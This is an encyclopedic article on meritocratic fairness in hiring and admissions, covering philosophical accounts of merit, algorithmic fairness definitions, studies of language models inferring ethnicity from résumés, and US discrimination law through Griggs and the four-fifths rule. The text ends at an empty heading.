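# Meritocratic fairness in selection: ranking applicants by legitimate qualifications

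## Selection, qualifications and equal treatment

Meritocratic fairness is a standard for how employers, universities and lenders choose among applicants. It requires them to rank applicants by qualifications that matter for the job, place or loan, never favour a less qualified applicant over a more qualified one, and treat equally qualified applicants alike. Political philosophers discuss the standard as part of equality of opportunity. In the 2010s, computer scientists also began to express it as a mathematical condition for programs that sort applicants.

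The standard matters only where applicants outnumber places. In many job markets they do, and the gap has grown. Britain's Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026) counted 141 applications for each graduate role and 96 for each apprenticeship; its average for graduate vacancies in 2002/3 was 38. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, cites data from the recruiting firm Ashby that show about 291 applications for every hire, against roughly 100 in early 2021. Employers can't try out that many people in the job, so they have to guess from the applications who would do it best. Many now use software that matches keywords and computes scores to make the first guess.

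### From application to offer

A firm with one post to fill collects features of each applicant from a CV and perhaps a test, such as a degree, six years in a similar job or a test mark. A recruiter or a program turns these features into a score, a single number that estimates how well the person would do. The firm then applies a selection rule to the scores to decide who gets the offer. The rule may be as simple as "highest score first", and it may involve chance, such as a coin toss when two scores tie. Some months later, a manager rates the new employee's work. If the firm uses such ratings to train a statistical model to score the next round of applicants, each rating becomes a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict.

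The score, the label and merit are easily confused. Merit is how well an applicant would meet the legitimate purposes of the post. Both the score and the label should track it, but usually nobody observes it directly. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes a "construct space", which holds the traits on which one would like to base a decision, from an "observed space", which holds what one can measure. In its hiring example, knowledge of the job is the construct, and years of experience are what the employer sees. People can spend years in a job without learning much. The measured feature may be a noisy copy of the trait, a blend of several traits, or something unrelated to any of them, and some traits may not appear in the data at all. Recruiters face the same problem. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30%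 more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) reports the complaint of LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, that it is now harder to know who can do the job.

Accurate labels can also fail to measure merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) describes two applicants for a job at a widget factory, Daryl and John. Daryl is more skilled, faster, more careful and more collegial. But the factory is full of racists who dislike Daryl's race, so he would make fewer widgets per hour there than John. A label based on widgets per hour would rank John first. Daryl still has more merit, so hiring John for his output would mean passing over the better candidate.

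Selection also determines whose outcomes get recorded. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that a parole board learns whether a prisoner reoffends only if it releases the prisoner. Similarly, employers see the work of the people they hire but never see what the rejected applicants would have done. This makes it hard for recruiters to find out whether their systems are weeding out qualified candidates. In a survey that Walker cites, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not doing so.

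Even perfect measurement of each applicant would not settle whom to select when an institution picks a group. Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues argue in *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021) that a person's worth then depends on who else is in the group. They measure it by the person's expected marginal contribution, which is how much the group's value is expected to rise when that person joins. For example, a sixth excellent programmer may add less to a team than its first decent salesperson. One fixed score per applicant is an acceptable simplification when people work largely on their own.

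### Three demands and four applicants

Meritocratic fairness combines three demands. The relevance demand is that only legitimate qualifications count. A firm may consider test marks, for example, but not family ties. People have long disagreed about which qualifications are legitimate. The ordering demand is that an applicant with more merit never has a lower chance of selection than one with less. The equal-chances demand is that applicants of equal merit have equal chances, a version of what economists who study fair division call equal treatment of equals.

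Ordering and equal chances fit into one line of mathematics. Write mᵢ for the merit of applicant i and pᵢ for that applicant's probability of selection. Then for every pair of applicants:

if mᵢ ≥ mⱼ, then pᵢ ≥ pⱼ.

When two applicants have equal merit, the condition applies in both directions, so their probabilities of selection must be equal. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) use an equivalent condition, under which one applicant may have a higher chance than another only if the first has strictly more merit. They note that a weaker condition could require only that applicants of identical merit get identical treatment. That would let an employer give the least qualified applicants the highest chance of selection, as long as applicants of equal merit had equal chances.

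A small case shows how the demands differ. Two posts are open, and applicants A, B, C and D have merit 90, 85, 85 and 70. Applicant A gets one post, which leaves one for B and C, who are equally good. Because the job can't be divided between them as money could, the only thing the employer can give them equally is a chance of getting it. The table compares that solution with four other ways of filling the posts.

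| How the employer fills the two posts | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of D | Expected total merit hired | Demand broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire A, toss a coin between B and C | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 175 | None |
| Hire A, then take B for having more years of experience | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 175 | Equal chances |
| Turn A away as overqualified, hire B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 170 | Ordering |
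| Hire A for being the director's daughter, toss a coin between B and C | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 175 | Relevance |
| Draw two of the four names from a hat | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 165 | None |

An employer who chooses B over C for experience counts that experience twice. Experience is a legitimate qualification, but B and C have equal merit, which here means that C's other strengths, such as a better test mark, already make up for B's greater experience. C loses a one-in-two chance of being chosen, and the firm gains nothing, because expected merit stays at 175.

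The row for the director's daughter has exactly the same numbers as the coin toss in the first row, because she happens to be the best applicant. The ordering and equal-chances demands concern only people's chances, so both rows get the same result under each demand. Relevance concerns the employer's reasons, so to check it, an outside auditor with perfect knowledge of everyone's merit and chances would still have to learn why the firm chose A.

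Drawing names at random passes all three tests because it uses no illegitimate qualification, gives nobody a lower chance than a less qualified rival, and treats B and C alike. But it gives the firm ten points less expected merit. Taken strictly, the tests therefore forbid favouring the worse applicant but don't require favouring the better one. Some definitions add that requirement. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), which models college admissions, calls a rule meritocratic only if it gives every available place to a high-type candidate for as long as any remain.

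The equal-chances demand also applies only to applicants whose merit is exactly equal. If C's merit drops from 85 to 84, an employer may give B the post outright, and C loses an even chance of the job over one point. Because real scores are rarely accurate to one point, some people would draw lots between near-equals as well.

### Formal equality of opportunity

The closest political principle is formal equality of opportunity, which rules out the draw from a hat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* defines it, positions that confer advantages must be open to all applicants, selectors must judge applications on their merits, and the offer must go to the most qualified applicant. If there are several posts, selectors fill them in rank order. A lottery satisfies the principle only if the applicants are equally qualified or there is no feasible and cost-effective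 way to tell them apart. The coin toss between B and C is allowed because they are equally qualified.

The principle also applies to an earlier stage, which the three demands don't cover. Suppose a fifth person, E, has merit 95 but never heard about the posts because the firm mentioned them only to friends of its staff. The firm can treat A, B, C and D impeccably and still violate formal equality of opportunity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, firms in a market economy must advertise their jobs early and widely enough to give every potential applicant a fair chance to apply.

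The principle is also limited to public life, so nobody has to choose friends or dinner guests on merit. It does not cover how A became so well qualified. That falls under fair equality of opportunity, the stronger principle that people should also have comparable chances to become qualified.

### Where the idea and the word came from

The idea that a good should go to whoever can best use it is much older than the job market. In the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether, among equally skilled flute players, the better born should get the better flutes. He says no, because high birth does not make them play better, and the better instrument should go to the better player. The passage contains both a test of relevance, which birth fails, and a rule for ranking people. Aristotle's wider theory makes rewards proportional to merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meritocracy illustrates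 this with 100 units of a good divided among three people. One has twice the merit of each of the others, so the shares are 50, 25 and 25.

Some states put the idea into practice through examinations. In China under the Sui dynasty (581–618), the Imperial Examinations began to partly replace nepotism and aristocratic influence as the way into the state bureaucracy. They were open to the public and lasted until the early twentieth century. Britain's civil service adopted open examinations in the nineteenth century. In France, the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789 made all citizens eligible for public positions "without distinction except that of their virtues and talents". Napoleon took up the slogan "careers open to talents", which philosophers still use to mean formal equality of opportunity.

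These traditions defended selection by merit for different reasons. The Confucian thinkers behind the Chinese tradition mainly wanted good government. Aristotle, on the common reading, thought that justice is people getting what they deserve, and that distribution by merit achieves this. In the case of Daryl and John, an employer who selects on merit for the sake of results has no reason to do so if hiring John would produce more widgets, whereas an employer who thinks the better applicant deserves the job has to hire Daryl and accept the lower output.

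The word "meritocracy" was first used in the 1950s, as an insult. It appeared in print in 1956 in pieces by three English academics, Jean Floud, Alan Fox and Paul Lamartine Yates. Michael Young, who is often credited with coining it, made it famous with a satire in 1958. The claim that Hannah Arendt used it in 1954 relies on a misdated article, which was first published in 1958 and did not originally contain the word. *Young and old meritocracy* (Littler, 2018) quotes Fox's description of a society that carefully selects "the gifted, the smart, the energetic, the ambitious and the ruthless", helps them into positions of dominance and then pays them a large bonus as well. Fox thought that better ways of sorting people had never been the socialist vision. Littler traces the word's shift to a positive meaning to the 1970s, when the sociologist Daniel Bell recommended meritocracy as a way to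 raise productivity, and to the right-wing think tanks of the 1980s.

Fox objected mostly to the size of the rewards and to the winners becoming an entrenched class. Someone can share those objections and still want the best applicant to get the post, as Young did. An encyclopedia article on his book, *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, quotes a 2001 newspaper essay in which he wrote: "It is good sense to appoint individual people to jobs on their merit."

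### Fairness to individuals and fairness between groups

Much of the computer science literature starts from group fairness, which is any requirement that some statistic, such as the share of applicants selected, be equal across groups defined by race, sex or another protected attribute. It is easy to check, but Chouldechova and Roth note that it gives guarantees only to "average" members of each group. A firm could hire the best two of ten men and the worst two of ten women. The selection rates would match at 20%, but eight women would have lost out to less qualified women. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe a milder version that apparently happens, in which firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. Treating like cases alike can also produce unequal rates. In another of their examples,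 a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, against one in ten of everyone else. A lender who shows the better loan to everybody with a high score treats like cases alike, but reaches 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority. Joseph and colleagues explicitly accept such gaps. Their condition requires only that a member of the less creditworthy group who is at least as good a risk as a rival never has the lower chance. Whether a lender or an employer may rely on this condition to justify a gap depends on whether the scores measure the two groups equally well.

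## Which qualifications are legitimate

A score can be equally accurate for every group and still reward the wrong thing. An airline could rate the looks of its cabin crew applicants very accurately and would still have to explain why looks should count. The relevance demand therefore requires a test of which qualifications are legitimate. On one view, any feature that predicts performance in the job is legitimate. On a second, only the excellences internal to the role are legitimate, such as a carpenter's skill with wood. On a third, any feature is legitimate if it helps an enterprise advance its morally legitimate aims by permissible means.

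### Performance, craft and permissible means

An employer can check whether a feature predicts performance by comparing it with the later results of the people hired. But treating every predictive feature as a qualification includes some that shouldn't count. In the widget factory, the racist staff would lower Daryl's output, so race predicts widgets per hour, and John's race becomes a qualification. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin once accepted a similar conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on meritocracy quotes him as saying in 1985 that if a black skin would enable a doctor to do a particular medical job better, then it was "merit" as well. By 2000 he had changed his mind and compared colour to height. He thought that a tall student may contribute more on a university's basketball court, and a black student may contribute more to its other goals in the classroom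 and dormitory, but that neither trait is a merit. On this later view, usefulness can still be a reason to select someone, but it is separate from merit.

Judging applicants by internal excellence gives the right result for Daryl, who is the more skilled and careful worker whatever his colleagues do to his output. This standard is harder to apply to jobs that serve several goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality of opportunity points out that a good psychotherapist may help patients in several distinct ways, and nobody has a definitive way to weigh them against each other. Two good therapists may then have no ranking. Employers may also have decent reasons for not wanting the finest craftsman. A carpenter who will do only superb work is a poor fit for a firm that builds affordable houses.

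The same entry settles on the third answer, that an application has merit to the degree that choosing this person would advance the enterprise's morally legitimate aims by means that are morally permissible and, in particular, not wrongfully discriminatory. Cheap housing is a legitimate aim, so the firm may turn the perfectionist carpenter away. Making widgets at a profit is also a legitimate aim, but the clause about means excludes race as a qualification in the widget factory, because the employer would be earning the profit by giving in to the staff's racism.

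Many defenders of merit say that racial discrimination is wrong because it ignores merit. That explanation is circular if the definition of merit already excludes whatever is wrongfully discriminatory, and they would then need another account of why discrimination is wrong.

The definition also has some uncomfortable consequences. Suppose two lawyers apply to a firm. One is better at legal work but comes from a family without money. The other is worse at it but has wealthy friends who will become clients, and the firm hires her because she will bring in more revenue. The third answer seems to allow this choice, since the firm's aim is lawful and nobody need be prejudiced. But anyone who thinks merit means being good at law will think the firm plainly failed to hire the better lawyer.

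### Reaction qualifications

The lawyer's friends, the factory staff and the airline's passengers all affect an applicant's value by how they respond to her. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer named such assets "reaction qualifications" in 1983. Andrew Mason later defined them as qualifications that count because of the reactions of people the successful candidate will deal with. A saleswoman's friendly manner is one example, and white skin seems to be another when a shop's customers are racist.

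*Merit and Reaction Qualifications* (Wisniewska, 2024) describes a shop owner who wants to sell as many shoes as possible. She has no prejudice of her own, but she hires a white applicant because she knows her customers will buy less from a black salesperson. Ignoring all customer reactions would avoid this result, but it would also stop her from preferring a charming salesperson to a rude one. Wertheimer's solution was to disregard an applicant's advantage when it comes from satisfying desires that themselves violate equality of opportunity.

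That rule is hard to apply when a clinic prefers to hire a female gynaecologist. Many patients feel more comfortable with a woman, and most people see nothing wrong with a clinic taking that into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether this is acceptable may depend on the patients' motives. If they simply disliked men, or if they preferred a male doctor because they thought authority belongs to men, the clinic would be satisfying a desire that conflicts with equal opportunity. A clinic can tell which doctor patients ask for but rarely why, and its patients may have different motives.

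Mason's own proposal widens the net. He holds that there is a weighty moral reason not to count a reaction qualification if any of four things is true:

- the people reacting are culpably failing to treat some applicants as moral equals;
- their reactions express an objectionable meaning, even if they are not to blame for it;
- counting the reaction would unfairly disadvantage some applicants by giving their interests too little weight;
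- counting it would on balance worsen existing unfair disadvantages, or contribute to violations of rights.

Wisniewska thinks this excludes too much. In her counterexample, a record label chooses between two equally talented singers and signs the better-looking one because audiences will like her more. Mason's last two conditions would probably forbid this. Wisniewska agrees that the label's standard is open to criticism, but argues that the label treats the singers fairly by that standard, because society considers looks part of an entertainer's job. Race is not part of a salesperson's job, even where it affects sales, just as skill at blackmail would not make someone a better salesperson, even though it might help him sell a lot of shoes.

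She therefore proposes two tests, and a reaction qualification must pass both. The first, transparency, requires that applicants be able to foresee the criterion from widely held ideas about the job and prepare for it. A hospital that tested nurses on JavaScript would fail this test. The second, non-discrimination, requires that the criterion not violate the community's anti-discrimination norms, either openly or through a seemingly neutral proxy. If audiences treated whiteness as part of a singer's good looks, applicants could foresee the criterion, but a record label still could not legitimately use it.

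The two approaches probably disagree about the lawyer. If everyone knows that law firms want people who bring in clients, having wealthy friends would pass Wisniewska's tests, whereas Mason's conditions about unfair disadvantage count against it. Her approach is easier for an employer to apply, but it is limited by the norms it relies on. She concedes that it is of little use in societies with no anti-discrimination norms, and she treats body size as a hard case because the norm against judging people by it is still forming. As norms change, a rejection that was fair by her tests could be unfair a decade later.

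### What people count as relevant

Some tests of legitimacy rely on common ideas about jobs, which Teodora Tomova Shakur and L. Taylor Phillips examined in nine studies published in 2022. Tomova Shakur describes one of them in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In that study, 1,500 American adults each considered selection based on one of 15 attributes, including race, age, educational attainment and attractiveness. They rated how fair the selection would be, how much people control the attribute, and how relevant it is to most jobs. Participants rated selection as fairer when they thought the attribute was more controllable or more relevant, and when the two conflicted, relevance mattered more. They thought it fair to select on age and disability, which people can't control, because they considered both highly relevant.

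The pattern also held for legally protected attributes and among people who make hiring decisions at work. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *When Discrimination Meets Meritocracy*, Tomova Shakur concludes that people use merit "to launder their selfish preferences". The surveys show only that people who find an attribute relevant also find it fair to use, which could happen with or without a selfish motive. Participants also rated relevance to "most jobs", and someone who thinks age matters in general may not think it matters for a particular accountant. Still, common opinion about relevance offers older and disabled applicants little protection. If Wisniewska's approach protects them, the protection has to come from her non-discrimination test.

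*The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness* (Estornell, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger role for relevance. In a pilot survey, 50 people rated features such as eyesight, age and arrest record for a job labelling photographs. Fairness ratings rose by about 0.9 points for each point of relevance and did not vary with how much control people have over the feature. The researchers then asked 114 people to recommend one of two programs for hiring workers to name dog breeds. The two programs came from a set of three. The first used only past performance at the task, the second added eyesight and age, and the third also added the occupation and income of the applicant's parents. The researchers made up the accuracy figures, which rose with each addition. Participants preferred the more accurate programs and judged the one that used parental background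 the fairest.

The 1,404 people who applied for the work differed somewhat from the selectors. The researchers hired at random but told each applicant that a program had decided, then gave everyone a dollar and asked whether they would share it with the selector. Among rejected applicants who had seen no accuracy figures, fewer shared anything if the program had supposedly used parental background. Rejected applicants seemed to want a connection they could understand, while selectors treated prediction as enough to make a feature relevant. Applicants with poor eyesight were also less content than the rest, by about one point on a five-point scale. The extra work paid only 50 cents, so feelings about a real career could be stronger and might follow a different pattern.

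Whether people control a feature may matter more outside hiring. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), a study of programs that predict criminal risk, also found that relevance had the strongest effect, but its respondents were more willing to accept features that people had chosen for themselves.

### Merit that depends on the rest of the team

When people's work interacts, no feature has a fixed value, which is why Kleine Buening and colleagues measure merit by expected marginal contribution. For applicant i, their formula is

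EMCᵢ(U, π) = Σₐ π(a) [U(a + i) − U(a)].

Here a is a possible set of people to hire, π(a) is the probability that the selection rule picks that set, and U(a) is the set's expected value to the employer. The bracket is the value i would add to the set, which is zero if i already belongs to it. The sum averages this value over all the sets the rule might pick.

In one example, Alice, Bob, Carlos and David apply to join an engineering team. Alice and Bob are worth 2 as a pair, Alice and Carlos are worth 1, and Carlos and David are worth 1. Every other set of applicants, including any set of three or four, is worth 0. Game theorists would usually measure each person's contribution by the Shapley value, a special case of the formula that weights the possible teams in a way that treats all applicants alike. The Shapley value is 1/6 for Alice, 0 for Bob and Carlos, and −1/6 for David.

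Now suppose the employer sees that Alice is always at least as useful as David, and decides never to pick him without her. If the employer chooses evenly among the 12 sets that remain, the contributions become 3/12 for Alice, 1/12 for Bob, −1/12 for Carlos and −2/12 for David. Bob has moved ahead of Carlos, although neither has changed. Carlos used to get credit for being the only person who can work with David, but under the new rule David never needs him.

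This undermines the idea of a single ranking. The ordering demand compares applicants by merits that are fixed before anyone chooses, but here the merits depend on the selection rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the demand with two conditions. If one applicant has a higher chance of selection than another, selecting only the first of the two must be worth at least as much as selecting only the second. And always including any one applicant must not raise the expected value. Hiring Alice and Bob for certain meets both conditions. Hiring Carlos and David also meets them, for half the value, because no single addition or swap would improve that team. Putting Alice in David's place would leave the value at 1, so she has no complaint on her own, only jointly with Bob.

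The researchers also tested their definition on university admissions. They built a simulator from the application and exam records of a five-year master's programme in Norway, generated 5,000 past students, and used a model trained on those students to choose among 200 new applicants. The simulated faculty valued good results in three compulsory courses and a balance between them, with a small deduction for each place. A rule that could accept or reject each applicant separately got close to the best value and nearly met both conditions. A rule that applied one formula to everyone's school grades did much worse, and often gave a higher chance of admission to the applicant who would have added less value. Requiring admission rates for men and women to be within ten percentage points of each other also lowered the value and produced more such reversals.

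Much of this follows from the aim the researchers gave the faculty. If the faculty wanted only the highest total marks, each student's contribution would not depend on who else was in the class, and ranking applicants by predicted marks would be enough. If balance matters, the faculty must choose between the best class and a rule that applicants can understand. With a published formula, pupils know which grades to work for, but they cannot prepare for a standard that depends on who else applies.

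### Permitted features and permitted paths

Once an employer has decided which features may count, computer scientists can turn the decision into a condition on the selection rule. The simplest is conditional parity: among applicants with the same permitted features, every group must have the same selection rate. If D = 1 means selection, A is the protected attribute and L stands for the permitted features, then

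P(D = 1 | A = a, L = l) = P(D = 1 | A = b, L = l)

for all groups a and b and every value l. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, show that several other proposed definitions are instances of it.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men but only 20 of the women have relevant experience. A firm hires half of the experienced applicants and a tenth of the others, whatever their sex. It hires 34 men and 18 women, and conditional parity holds because experience accounts for the whole gap.

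The result of the test then depends on which qualifications go into L. A firm that wanted to hire few women could add "no career breaks" to the list, and the test would no longer detect any hiring gap between men and women that was due to looking after children. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that decision makers can game the condition in this way and recommends leaving the list to domain experts or lawyers. That takes the choice away from the decision makers, but the experts still need some basis for deciding which qualifications are legitimate.

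Admissions at Berkeley are the standard example of the problem. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better than men. Women therefore appear disadvantaged only if L, the set of legitimate qualifications, excludes department.

Causal models let people argue more precisely about which qualifications are legitimate. In these models, an arrow runs from each cause to its effects, so people can permit or forbid each path from the protected attribute to the decision. At Berkeley, one path might run directly from gender to admission, while another runs through department. As *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) recounts, Chiappa and Isaac labelled the direct path unfair and the path through department fair. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018)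 uses such labels to require that each applicant receive the same decision they would have received if their protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. Forbidding all paths yields a stricter standard called counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes. *PopResume* (2026) applies the path-by-path method to résumé screeners and permits the paths that American law would accept as business necessity.

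Someone who believes that hostile departments deter women from applying could also object to gender affecting admission through choice of department, and no one could prove them wrong from the admissions figures. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general result. It calls a feature "resolving" if one accepts the protected attribute's influence on it as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving feature. A causal model with unresolved discrimination and one without it can produce exactly the same statistics, so a test that uses only those statistics cannot always tell them apart. One also needs assumptions about causes and a moral view of which causes are acceptable.

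People also disagree about whether to presume that a feature is legitimate. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptic, who forbids every causal path from the protected attribute to the decision unless a resolving feature justifies it, and a benevolent observer, who permits every path unless it runs through a proxy. A proxy is a feature, such as a name, that stands in for the protected attribute. The employer has to defend each feature under the sceptic's view, while critics have to find the proxies under the benevolent observer's.

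### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

An employer cannot avoid these problems by deleting race and sex from the data, an approach computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness". As *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains, other features, alone or in combination, contain the same information. For example, a first name or a browsing history may reveal an applicant's sex.

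Removing names does not solve the problem either, because language models can infer ethnicity from other details. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to fit common stereotypes of four ethnic groups and two genders. Eighteen language models then guessed ethnicity with F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, between 0.925 and 0.997. When the researchers removed the details step by step for one model, its score stayed high until they removed languages, then fell to 0.13.

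Because the languages were removed last, this left open whether the other details would have been enough without them. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested that by giving all 620 of their résumés the same language entry and varying only the prose about community work and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time. They always succeeded with explicit cues, but with the faintest cues the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models. Some traits are also easier to recover than others. In the German résumés of *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), gender remained easy to recover after anonymisation, but ethnicity did not. Although the models in Chen and Xiao's study often identified the background, the study detected no effect on their shortlisting.

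Deleting the proxy itself can fail too. Suppose that former pupils of a certain boys' school get 4 extra points from referees who like the school. Let P be 1 for former pupils and 0 for everyone else, let X be the referee's rating, and let the score be

R = λ_P P + λ_X X.

If the employer deletes the school from the data, λ_P is 0. With λ_X = 1, former pupils still get their 4 points, because the school has already raised X. Setting λ_P to −4 cancels the advantage, but this requires data on who went to the school. Kilbertus and colleagues state the general requirement as P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)), which means that the distribution of scores must stay the same whichever value someone sets the proxy to from outside. Deleting the proxy is enough only when it has no influence on the other features.

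Removing every feature that correlates with a protected attribute would also remove much legitimate information, such as the experience that more men than women had in the example above, so we need a way to tell which features are proxies. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) compares definitions based on correlation, causes and intentions, and concludes that no single one is clearly right. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) discusses a causal definition by Prince and Schwarcz, under which using a feature is proxy discrimination if the feature predicts the outcome because the protected attribute itself affects the outcome.

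The widget factory fits this definition well. Suppose its owner deletes race from the records and trains a program to predict widgets per hour from the remaining data. If the town is segregated, the program will learn to give lower scores to applicants from Daryl's postcode, because the postcode indicates his race and the staff's hostility to his race lowers his output. A forklift licence might also be more common among white applicants, but it would predict output because people who hold one can drive a forklift.

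## Job-relatedness in discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against employment discrimination, would give Daryl two ways to sue the widget factory. If the owner turned him away because of his race, Daryl could claim disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. If the owner rejected him because a program gave low scores to his postcode, Daryl could claim disparate impact, which covers practices that don't mention race or sex but exclude one group more than another, unless the employer can show that the job calls for them.

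Neither claim requires employers to hire on merit. Title VII forbids employers from acting on certain reasons but not others, so a firm may usually hire the director's daughter over a better qualified stranger. Courts examine a qualification only when an applicant suspects the employer is using it to hide a forbidden reason, or when it excludes one group more than others.

### Disparate treatment

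Employers rarely admit to discriminating, so applicants usually have to prove it indirectly. The Supreme Court set out a way to do this in McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973). An applicant first shows that she was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and that it went on looking for people with her qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting her. She wins if she can prove that the reason is a pretext for discrimination. If the employer says it wanted experience but hired a man with less of it than she had, that helps her prove pretext.

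The law is also clear that race cannot count as a reaction qualification. The shoe shop owner who hires a white salesperson to please racist customers has discriminated intentionally, whatever her own views. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, applies the same rule to the preferences of co-workers, which covers the widget factory. Title VII allows an employer to select by sex, religion or national origin, though never by race, where the characteristic is a "bona fide occupational qualification" reasonably necessary to the normal running of the business. The clinic that wants a female gynaecologist would have to rely on this exception.

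### Griggs v. Duke Power

The American law of disparate impact began with a dispute at a power plant in Draper, North Carolina. Before the Civil Rights Act, Duke Power employed black workers only in its labour department. Quimbee's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* recounts that the highest-paid worker there earned less than the lowest-paid worker in any other department. In 1955 the company began to require a high-school diploma for jobs in the other departments and for transfers into the better ones. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it also began to require new applicants to those departments to take written tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. It later let existing employees without diplomas transfer if they passed both tests. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

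Willie Griggs and twelve other black employees sued Duke Power over its requirements of a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971) gives figures for the effect of both requirements. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. In another case, 58% of white applicants and 6% of black applicants had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

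Duke Power had not studied whether diplomas or test marks were related to the work. A vice-president testified that the requirements would generally improve the quality of the workforce. But white employees whom the company had hired without diplomas before 1955 were doing their jobs well and winning promotions.

The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the company pointed out that Title VII expressly allows professionally developed ability tests. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously for the employees. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the act also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Employers could keep using tests, but the tests had to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Burger added that Congress, far from disparaging job qualifications, had made them the controlling factor so that race and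 sex would become irrelevant.

### The order of proof

In Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), a suit by salmon cannery workers, the Supreme Court made disparate impact harder to prove by leaving the burden of persuasion on the plaintiffs throughout. Congress reversed that part of the decision in 1991 and wrote the current sequence of burdens of proof into Title VII.

The firm in the earlier example hired 34 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women. A rejected woman who sues must first identify a particular practice, here the preference for experience, and prove that it causes the gap. The firm must then prove that the preference is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it succeeds, she can still win by showing that the firm refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. She might propose a short trial task that predicts performance as well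 as experience does and that more women pass.

Title VII does not define business necessity. In Lanning v. SEPTA (1999), a federal appeals court considered a requirement that applicants to Philadelphia's transit police run a mile and a half in 12 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. The court held that, to qualify as a business necessity, such a cut-off must measure the minimum qualifications necessary for doing the job successfully. An employer who thinks faster officers are always better officers would find this standard too strict, because it limits the employer's ability to reject adequate applicants in favor of better ones.

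### The four-fifths rule and validation

In 1978 four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines contain a rule of thumb for deciding when a gap is large enough to matter. Agencies divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one, and generally treat a result below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact. For the firm above, the calculation is

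0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53,

so it fails. With 34 men hired, it would need to hire 28 women to pass. The same firm satisfied conditional parity, which takes the legitimacy of experience for granted. The four-fifths rule leads agencies to ask the firm for evidence of it.

The four-fifths rule can be impossible to satisfy when few people apply. Suppose six men and three women apply for four posts. If the firm hires three men and one woman, the selection rates are 50% and 33%, a ratio of 0.67. If it hires two of each, the men's rate is half the women's. Every other split also fails. The guidelines therefore tell agencies that large differences based on few people may not count as adverse impact. They also say that smaller differences may count if they are statistically and practically significant.

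An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is supposed to validate it, which means collecting evidence that it is related to the job. The guidelines accept three kinds of evidence:

| Kind of validity | What the employer must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict or correlate with important parts of work behaviour | Applicants with higher test marks later make fewer errors |
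| Content | The test is a representative sample of important parts of the job | Welders weld a joint |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well | A test measures spatial reasoning, which crane operators need |

For criterion-related validation, which looks like the most direct method, the guidelines generally ask for a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level. But if the employer hired only people with high marks, the range of marks among its staff may be too narrow to show whether marks predict job performance. Managers' ratings may also be biased against the group that the test excludes. Content validation avoids both problems. It suits skills that applicants can demonstrate on the spot, but the guidelines don't accept it for a test of general intelligence like Duke Power's.

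A valid test doesn't automatically justify ranking applicants by score. Under the guidelines, an employer may rank applicants on a content-valid test if it can show that higher scores are likely to mean better work. For example, a call centre may need staff who type 40 words a minute to keep up with callers, but someone who types 90 may be no better at the job. The ordering demand assumes that a higher score means greater merit across the whole range of scores, and employers often have evidence only that a minimum score is needed.

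### Ricci v. DeStefano

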